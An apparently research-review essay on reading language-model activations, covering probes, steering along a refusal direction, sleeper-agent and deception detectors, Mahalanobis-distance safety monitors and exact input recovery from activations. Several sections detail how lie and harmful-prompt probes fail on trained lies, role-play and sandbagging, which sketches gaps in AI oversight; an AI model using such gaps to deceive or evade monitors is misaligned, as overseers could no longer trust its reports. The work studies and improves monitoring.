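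A third method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to h. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) in which the direction is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. Moving h along this direction strongly affects whether the model refuses.

Researchers can use a successful probe to predict how a model will respond to a change in its internal state without regenerating any text or activation. This is evidence against the thesis that understanding a model requires a decoder that can regenerate its inputs. However, the prediction covers only one behaviour, and Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

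Some uses of a probe, such as raising an alarm, don't require a causal test. An alarm can rely on a correlation, provided that the correlation still holds where people use the alarm. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears in their input. They used the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was over 99%, where chance is 50%.

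### One question at a time

The erasure formula also shows that a probe uses very little of h. Nothing left in h̃ affects the probe's score. If h has 5,000 entries, two activations can differ in 4,999 independent directions and still get the same food score. One might come from the white sauce recipe and the other from a recipe for poisoning someone.

More probes would cover more directions, but each would still require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, which is Huang and colleagues' objection. If an auditor runs fifty probes and none responds, the auditor has learned only about those fifty properties. This limitation seems more basic than the others, because making the probes more accurate would not remove it.

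Researchers can also easily misidentify what a probe detects. The labelled examples determine which property it learns to detect, but the labels may match several properties equally well. A probe trained on lies and honest answers may detect lying or some other difference between the two sets.

### Safety probes on unfamiliar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught only 0% to 43%. A badly placed threshold may explain some of that drop, but further experiments suggest that the probes were responding to wording. When GPT-4o turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example,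 the probes still flagged most of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a form of V-information that measures only what a reader gains beyond some other variable. If that variable were the wording of the prompt, these probes might have gained very little from the activations.

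Good transfer from one topic to another can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history (AUROC 1.000). But the lies all followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four models that had been told to lie about simple facts, then tested the probes on lies that arose in other ways, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model lied by picking a different answer from its usual one under similar pressure, the probes did no better than chance. Training on more of the instructed lies usually made transfer slightly worse, perhaps because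 it fitted the probes more closely to the instruction to lie.

An overseer would worry more about a model that learned during training to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One set of models, for example, treats the user as a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. To make sure the denials were lies, the researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth.

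Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. For a standard deception probe, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell. For a probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both probes, so part of the loss comes from thresholds that no longer suit the data. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an influential earlier study had set its threshold. The study had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate, and the corrected figure is 73.2%.

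A probe that seems to detect lying may instead be detecting the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most published probes could tell the characters' false answers from the model's normal true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But only the false answers followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate the two by detecting that prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

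Another test checked whether the probes distinguished truth from following instructions. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and each probe scored "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, against "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the published probes scored below chance, most under 0.2, so their honesty scores apparently rose when the answer followed instructions. The exception had scored only 0.20 on the characters' answers.

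Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions with prompts requiring a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters, whichever prompt came first. Its perfect scores on the obedience test and two similar ones are less impressive, because the researchers had designed its training data with those tests in mind. There may be other confounders. On another model, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.17 when true and false answers were given under the same character prompt.

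One can also dispute the paper's definition of a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model says as its normal assistant self. A probe that doesn't flag the model as lying when it plays a flat-earther might be tracking what the character believes, which is the right thing to track on some views of role-play.

Activations may contain a more general signal despite these failures. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROC was 0.71 on one set of responses about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.94 and 0.87, so the activations contained the information, but the original probes had learned the wrong direction.

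Restricting the original probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions closed most of the gap, but choosing them required labelled examples of the new deception. Without those examples, a language model that chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging.

How well a probe works on new kinds of conversation also depends on the property it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds that should show the same property. On real conversations, AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Failures to follow instructions included needless refusals, embellishments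 and contradictions of a source the user had supplied. Such a mixed group may have no single direction for a linear probe to find.

Each kind was easy to learn separately. Fewer than 20 examples of a kind were typically enough for a probe to make half of its eventual improvement on that kind, but somebody had to know the kind existed to collect those examples.

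## Generative and discriminative classifiers on shortcuts and unfamiliar data

Many deception probes that fail on new kinds of lie seem to have learned a shortcut, such as detecting the instruction to lie. Their training does not discourage this, because a discriminative classifier only has to predict the label. A generative classifier has to model the activations in each class, so it might have to learn about the lie as well as the instruction. It is also a little closer to a decoder, since it represents how activations arise from a label, though it does not turn an activation back into text.

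### Two routes to a label

A probe directly estimates p(y|h), the probability of label y given activation h. A generative classifier estimates p(h|y), how likely the activation is under each label, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate p(y|h). It multiplies p(h|y) by the prior p(y) and divides by the sum of these products over all labels.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression, a discriminative classifier with the same form as a simple probe, to naive Bayes, a generative classifier that models each feature separately within each class. Logistic regression reaches a lower error if it has enough data, but naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error with much less data. Treating the features as independent within each class lets naive Bayes learn from fewer examples, but it limits the classifier's accuracy when they are not independent.

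Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets. Among 12-layer models, the generative classifiers did better with few examples, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. Among one-layer models, every method was close to chance with few examples, and only the discriminative one improved with more. An overseer with twenty examples of a new kind of lie might therefore do better with a generative probe, but the old result doesn't guarantee it.

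### Lying without an instruction

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first represents whether the model is lying, and the second whether the prompt told it to lie. In the training data, the model lies exactly when the prompt tells it to, so lies centre on (+1, +1) and honest answers on (−1, −1). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, and the first is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the second. Lies and honest answers are equally common.

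If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), Bayes' rule gives the log odds of a lie as

8h₁ + 200h₂

Each weight is the gap between the class means divided by the variance, which gives 2/0.25 = 8 for the first coordinate and 2/0.01 = 200 for the second. The spurious cue gets 25 times the weight of the real property because its variance is lower. A logistic regression has the same form and, with ideal weights, would compute the same thing.

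Now suppose the model lies without an instruction, and its activation is (+1, −1). The log odds of a lie are 8 − 200 = −192, so both classifiers label the activation "honest" and put the probability of a lie at about 1 in 10⁸³. Modelling the data has not helped the generative classifier choose the right label or reduced its confidence in the wrong one.

But the generative classifier also computes p(h|y). The point is 4 standard deviations from the centre of the honest answers (2/0.5) and 20 from the centre of the lies (2/0.1). Only about 1 in 3,000 honest answers would be that far out, so a monitor could report that the activation fits neither class and flag it for human review. The discriminative classifier can't do this, because it never learned which activations are common. A generative classifier that outputs only p(y|h) can't either, because dividing by the sum in Bayes' rule removes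 the information about how common the activation is.

### Digits, photographs and house numbers

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of handwritten digits, called Analysis by Synthesis, that keeps some of this information. It runs something like the loop that Halle and Stevens proposed for speech. For each of the ten digits, they trained a separate variational autoencoder, a network that can generate images from a short code. Given a new image, the system tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, improves the best one over 50 steps, and scores the digit mainly on how closely the generated image matches the real one.

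Schott and colleagues also added a small constant, η, to each class's likelihood before dividing, which makes the probabilities nearly equal when no class fits the input. In the lying example, the likelihood relative to its peak is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, for "honest" and practically zero for "lie". With η = 0.01, the probability of "honest" falls from almost 1 to 0.51, while an ordinary honest answer still gets about 0.97.

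They tested the system with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake. When they limited the overall size of the change, the system was still right on 80% of images, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for the best defence then known. When the attacker could instead change every pixel by up to 0.3, the generative system was right on 8% of images and the rival defence on 88%. A version of the generative system that first turned every pixel black or white got 77%. The changes that fooled the system often made the digit look ambiguous to people too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a preliminary version was only 54% accurate even without an attack.

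Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, examined why photographs are much harder than digits for generative classifiers. They took pairs of images from different classes, gradually blended one into the other, and checked whether a generative classifier would reject the blends as improbable. With digits, the classifier accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. With CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, even though the same threshold rejected about a fifth of the real photographs.

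Fetaya and colleagues think this happens because the label hardly matters to a model of the whole image. With ten classes, knowing the label can improve the average log-likelihood by at most log 10, or about 2.3, while the log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands. A model that maximises likelihood therefore gains almost nothing from learning what separates the classes. To check this, they pasted digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it no longer assigned blends a low likelihood. They also constructed a case in which a nearly perfect generative classifier can be attacked on about half of its inputs, with no drop in likelihood that would reveal the attack.

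Likelihood can fail as a warning even when the unfamiliar data looks nothing like the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, so it gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this failure as most likely when the unfamiliar data is "simpler" than the training data.

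Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. A Gaussian with 5,000 independent coordinates is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 71 standard deviations away. Their test checks whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, so an input can fail by being too probable. It detected the foreign data in several difficult cases, though not all.

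### Shortcuts in larger classifiers

The best evidence for the generative approach is more recent. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used five benchmarks on which a shortcut that works in training stops working at test time. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training photographs are men. In Camelyon17, the tissue slides used for testing come from a hospital that supplied no training slides.

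For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, and chose the label that gave the smallest denoising error. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each comment and chose the label that made the comment most probable. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without the shifted data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means either the worst-scoring group or data from a new source. For shifted data, the discriminative figure is the best of four methods, three of which were designed to help with such shifts.

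| Benchmark | Familiar data, standard classifier | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, best discriminative | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

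The generative classifiers come first on all five shifts, but their lead ranges from half a point on CelebA to more than 46 points on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the gain comes with a loss of almost 11 points on familiar data.

Li and colleagues think the advantage comes from the training signal. Once a discriminative classifier can label most examples from the shortcut, those examples contribute little more to its training, whereas a generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input. Their measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation. Making the discriminative model bigger did not improve its results on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model still outperformed a discriminative one of the same size and design.

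In another control, Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of each comment and then its label, so that it modelled the data but still chose the label discriminatively. It scored 35.4% on the worst group, no better than a purely discriminative model (35.7%) and far below the generative classifier (61.4%). In this experiment, modelling the data helped only when the classifier also used that model to choose the label.

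The CelebA classifier also did not have to generate good images to classify well. It was already 90% accurate at a stage of training when its images had obvious flaws. Mixing any other distribution into p(x|y), in the same proportion for every class, does not change which class has the highest likelihood, so an excellent classifier could still be useless for regenerating inputs.

Li and colleagues tested when generative classifiers do better, using artificial data with a real feature, a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand coordinates of noise. When the real feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative classifier did consistently worse than logistic regression. The formula from the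 lying example may explain the difference. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, the ideal weights for the real feature and the cue are 89 and 4.4 in the first case, but 5.6 and 4.4 in the second. A generative classifier gives the most weight to whatever is most consistent within each class, which helps only if the real feature is more consistent than the cue.

Later results are less favourable to generative classifiers. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, tested an autoregressive image model, which predicts an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier and 91.9% for ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. On sketches of the same objects, the autoregressive model got 34.0%, the diffusion classifier 53.7% and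 ResNet-50 45.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from training on noise and not from the generative objective. The diffusion classifier also did worse than ResNet-50 on three of the other four shifts, and it used about 100,000 times as much computation per image.

Kasa and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They deleted random tokens until each 12-layer classifier's score had dropped by 10%. This took deleting 38% of the tokens for the autoregressive classifier, 51% for the discriminative one and 54% for the diffusion one. But denoising can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues' CivilComments classifier was autoregressive. The studies also test different things. Deleting words or replacing photographs with sketches changes how the input looks, while the failures of deception probes are more like those in Waterbirds,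 where two things that used to occur together no longer do.

### Density models of activations

The simplest way to apply all this to a language model is to fit a Gaussian to the activations in each class. The distance of a new activation from class c, in standard deviations, is then its Mahalanobis distance:

d_c(h) = √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the class mean, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the coordinates vary and which of them vary together. The distances of 4 and 20 in the lying example are Mahalanobis distances. If the classes share one Σ, choosing the nearer class is the same as using a linear probe with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), so a Gaussian probe gives the same answer as that probe and also measures unfamiliarity.

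*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this with a model that screens prompts for safety. It averages the activations from the second-to-last layer, measures the distance to the "safe" and "unsafe" classes, and flags the prompt if even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. *TrajGuard* (2026) first compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, then uses separate covariance matrices for benign and malicious activations. Some form of compression is hard to avoid, because the covariance matrix of a 5,000-entry activation contains 12.5 million separate numbers.

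These detectors can work well. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites the MAAD benchmark, on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of misbehaviour by language models. But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that such distances are best read as signals of familiarity, not of confidence in a response. A detector based on them might flag a harmless recipe in an unusual dialect but miss a lie whose activation resembles those of honest answers. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that averaging over a text makes the method fail when familiar and unfamiliar texts have different activations but the same average.

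Unusual inputs are also harder to detect by distance when there are many dimensions. Suppose the lying example had 4,998 more coordinates, all varying in the ordinary way. A typical honest answer would then be about 71 standard deviations from the centre of its class, give or take 0.7. The uninstructed lie would be only about 0.1 further out, too little to distinguish it from an honest answer by distance alone.

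A Gaussian may also be too simple to describe activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models. Each diffusion model is given activations mixed with random noise and learns which direction to move them to remove the noise. Once trained, it can generate a new activation from pure noise.

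Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared the statistics of 50,000 generated activations with those of real ones. For the smaller Llama model, the Fréchet distance between the two sets was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations and 1.99 between a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and real activations. This measure compares only means and covariances, so a plain Gaussian could also do well on it. In a more demanding test, they mixed real activations half and half with noise, denoised them with the diffusion model, and put them back into the larger Llama model. This raised Llama's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

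The diffusion model is also useful for steering. Strong steering can produce activations unlike any the language model normally produces, which garbles the output. Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activations, then removed it with the diffusion model, which made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. Single units inside the diffusion model also helped predict the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions about the text. The best unit had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best single neuron in the larger Llama model and 0.76 for the best sparse autoencoder feature.

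Luo and colleagues trained their model without labels, so it models p(h) rather than p(h|y) and is not a generative classifier. It also treats each token position separately. They suggest that a high denoising error might flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work. The house-number result is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

None of these studies ran the obvious experiment for deception, which is to train a generative and a discriminative probe on instructed lies and then test both on lies that a model learned to tell in training. The results on shortcuts suggest that the generative probe would do better if lying leaves a more consistent trace in the activations than the instruction does. If the instruction leaves the clearer trace, both probes will probably miss the new lies, and the overseer will have to rely on the measure of unfamiliarity. Measuring unfamiliarity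 along a few well-chosen directions would keep the other dimensions from obscuring it, but Yoo and Skapars could choose those directions reliably only with labelled examples of the new deception.

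## Recovering the exact input from an activation

Taken literally, the claim about decoders requires regenerating the input, which generative classifiers don't do. Researchers first tried to recover inputs from image networks and got approximate results. For text, a 2025 theorem implies that exact recovery is almost always possible, but its proof also gives a strong reason to think that exact recovery does little to explain a model.

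### Inverting an image network

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took an activation Φ₀ that a network had computed from some image and searched for an image x that would produce nearly the same activation. They minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Φ(x) is the activation that the candidate image produces, so the first term measures the mismatch. R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the total.

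Searching for an image that matches a given activation, with a penalty on unnatural-looking images, recovered almost the original image from the early layers of a standard classifier. The last layer holds only 1,000 numbers, and searching from its activation for a photograph of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes. Repeated searches from one activation found different images that all produced nearly the same activation. A much weaker penalty gave an even closer match at the last layer (an error of 5.3% instead of 8.5%), but the images barely resembled anything natural, which means that much of the realism came from the penalty rather than the activation.

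Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to invert activations in one pass. They trained it to minimise the squared error between its output and the true image, and the best output by that measure is the average of all the images that share the activation. Suppose an activation records that there is a flamingo but not which side of the picture it is on. The ideal decoder will then draw two faint flamingos, one on each side, and this blur shows what the layer has discarded.

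The decoder's pictures from the last layer were blurry, but they kept the colours and rough positions that the earlier method had lost. The decoder also added details of its own. When Dosovitskiy and Brox gave it features computed from greyscale images, it often coloured the grass and sky correctly because it had learned their usual colours. In other pictures it produced the wrong colours. A correct detail in a reconstruction may therefore come from the decoder's training rather than the activation.

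### Why different texts give different activations

Text is easier in one respect. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a language model sends each one to a point in a space with thousands of continuous dimensions, so the points have plenty of room to avoid one another. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that they do:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ_T is the model's parameters after T steps of training, and r is the final activation at the last token. A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The theorem holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the random initialization of the parameters. The proof has three steps.

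For two different prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the model has parameters θ. The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0. Every part of the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly, so D is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single parameter, for example, θ² − 2 is zero at only two points on the number line.

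The second step rules out "zero everywhere" by finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, this setting can switch off everything except that token's initial vector and its position. If they differ earlier, it can make an attention head look almost entirely at the first mismatch. The parameter settings that cause a collision therefore occupy no volume, and random starting parameters have zero probability of landing on one, just as a random draw from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly √2. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

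The third step of the proof shows that gradient descent almost surely won't move the parameters onto a collision, because a training step can stretch or bend the space of parameters but can't flatten a region with volume into one without any. The proof covers any finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes that parameters and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer provides. An activation with 5,000 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^80,000 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the possible prompts of any length above about 5,100 tokens outnumber those values, so some of them must produce the same activation. Nearly all such prompts are gibberish, but the possibility of collisions is why the theorem's conclusion has to be tested on real models.

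Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models, again finding no collisions. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits produced none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

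### Recovering the text one token at a time

The theorem guarantees that an activation belongs to only one prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SIPIT to do this. It relies on the fact that, in an ordinary language model, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "butter", "flour" and "milk", and the hidden prompt is "butter milk". A researcher has a copy of the model and one layer's activations at both positions. The researcher runs the model on each word alone and finds that only "butter" reproduces the first activation. The researcher then tries "butter butter", "butter flour" and "butter milk", and only the last reproduces the second activation. This takes at most six checks, while testing every two-word prompt would take up to nine. The difference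 grows very quickly with prompt length.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V|, SIPIT needs at most T × |V| checks. With 100 tokens and a 50,000-word vocabulary, that is

100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000

By comparison, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of that length. Five million checks is also a worst case, because SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 checks instead of five million. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every 20-token test prompt exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds.

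SIPIT needs the activations at every position. For the white sauce recipe, that means about fifteen vectors, whereas h is only the one at the final full stop. According to the theorem, h alone determines the recipe if h comes from the final layer. But Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient way to recover text from a single activation, and leave that to future work. Trying every 15-token text would take up to 10⁷⁰ checks.

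Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that also needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. They replaced the unknown token with a vector that need not correspond to any real token, adjusted the vector until the model's activation matched the target, and then looked for a real token near it. In GPT-2 Small, this recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 47 times as fast as the more accurate version.

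Most of the slower method's mistakes were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose initial vectors lie close together. These tokens were the hardest to recover from the activations, even though they are the easiest to guess in a sentence. Names, digits and technical terms were rarely a problem. Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect a failed recovery without seeing the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model. The total mismatch in activations was around 10⁻¹¹ when every token was right, and typically some ten orders of magnitude larger when one was wrong.

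These results matter for privacy, since anyone who stores activations may in effect be storing the text. Their importance for interpretability is less clear. SIPIT resembles analysis by synthesis: it proposes a token, generates the activation that token would cause, and compares it with the given one. But it uses the target model itself as the generator, and the person running it doesn't need to know what any entry in h represents.

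### The untrained network

The second step of the proof applies to a network that has only just received its random starting weights. This network has read no text, and its next-token predictions are worthless. Yet different prompts already give it different activations, and SIPIT could recover the recipe from them word for word. The case against treating exact recovery as understanding is then short:

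1. Exact recovery is possible from the activations of an untrained network.
2. An untrained network has learned nothing about butter, sauces or English.
3. So the possibility of exact recovery is no evidence that a network has learned anything.
4. A person can recover the input from a trained network by the same steps as from an untrained one, so recovering it is no evidence that the person understands what the network learned.

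SIPIT's procedure is the same before and after training, so being able to invert a trained network with it does not give a person any understanding of what training added. This is true even if there is so little to understand in an untrained network that a person who can invert it perhaps does understand it.

A second example, from image classification, does not depend on probability. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier whose layers anyone can undo. Leaving out some rearranging of pixels, each block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

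u′ = v, and v′ = u + F(v)

One reverses the block by setting v = u′ and then u = v′ − F(u′), where F is a small neural network. This works whatever F computes, so the image can be recovered before or after training. The invertible network had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary network had the same error rate with about a seventh as many parameters, and an invertible network of roughly ordinary size had an error rate of 26.7%. Evidently, a network can classify well without discarding its input before the final step, but recovering the input doesn't show how the network classifies it.

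When the decoder's target is x, this is strong evidence against the sufficiency thesis, and it makes the necessity thesis less interesting. Anyone who has a language model's weights and its activations at every position already has a decoder, so having one can't distinguish people who understand the model from those who don't.

Nikolaou and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion that does follow from their theorem. If a probe fails to find some fact about the prompt, the activation still contains that information. For the same reason, a tool that describes activations in words may only be recovering the prompt, so inversion is a useful control for such tools. They also write that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", but this foundation is rather weak, since an untrained model is injective too.

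### Whether ease of recovery is a better measure

A defender of decoders can reply that SIPIT is the wrong test. It can make millions of checks against the model's own weights, so it recovers the input from a scrambled activation as easily as from an orderly one. Perhaps a better test is how much of the input a limited decoder can recover, which is V-information with the input as the thing to predict. If training organised the activations so that such a decoder recovered more, ease of recovery would be a sign of learning, and the untrained network would no longer be a counterexample.

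Experiments on images have mostly found the opposite. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, used the search method, without the penalty for unnatural images, on a trained network called VGG and on a copy with random weights. The random copy gave better pictures, especially from deep layers, where the trained network often failed to reproduce even the outlines. They favoured the random copy somewhat, because for each layer they tried several random draws and kept the one that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. But in the case they examined in detail, weights drawn without this selection also beat the trained ones.

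He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, found the same with trained decoders. A decoder for a version of VGG with random weights learned faster and made smaller errors than one for the trained version, and the gap widened in deeper layers. With AlexNet, the difference was very small. They suggest that training discards details that don't matter for classification and arranges the rest in a way that suits classification but hinders reconstruction.

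Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) make the most careful comparison, in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer of the networks they studied reads small patches of the previous layer's output. For one layer at a time, they measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild a patch from what the layer computed. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. They computed it for the trained layer, a layer of the same shape with random weights, and a layer trained to make reconstruction easy.

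Across 13 trained networks, the average difference in score between trained and random layers ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. It was negative in 10 of them, meaning that training left the input slightly harder to recover. But four of the 13 averages are smaller than 0.01 in size, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to separate from the effect of their choice of decoder. It may be fairer to conclude that training has no consistent effect on the score. The layers trained for reconstruction scored higher than both other kinds almost everywhere, so the layers' shape alone doesn't explain the low scores.

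Compression, the number of independent directions the input varies in per layer output, was the best predictor of recoverability. For example, four ResNet50 layers have identical shapes, but the one that compresses its input least is the easiest to invert. Their compression ratios are 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverability scores are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

Training affects these scores, but its effects can cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random layers. Copying the directions that the trained weights respond to raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying how strongly the weights respond along each direction lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each unit is active. In ResNet50, the three effects averaged +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and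 random layers was only −0.003. An overseer who saw only the overall difference might think that training had barely changed the network.

This study's results may not apply to language models, because it covers only image networks. It also measures recovery of each layer's own input, not of the original image. More powerful decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input, though replacing the linear decoder with the largest one changed the sign of the difference between trained and random layers in only 2 of 20 cases. A linear decoder can also misjudge which layer has kept more information. Spiridonov and colleagues tested this on tiny black-and-white patches, for which they could calculate the information exactly. When one encoder had learned a task and the other was random, the linear decoder picked the right one only 67.8% of the time. They had to add noise to make that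 test possible. Without noise, every encoder preserves the patch perfectly, so the amount of information preserved "carries no information about the encoder", which is the same point as the untrained-network argument.

A narrower version of the reply can be defended. Spiridonov and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's finding that a linear classifier can read an image's class more easily from deeper layers. In most of the networks that Spiridonov and colleagues tested, recovery of the input got worse with depth. Training seems to make the relevant part of the input easier to read, even as the whole becomes harder to rebuild. But a probe already measures how easily a limited reader can recover one chosen property.

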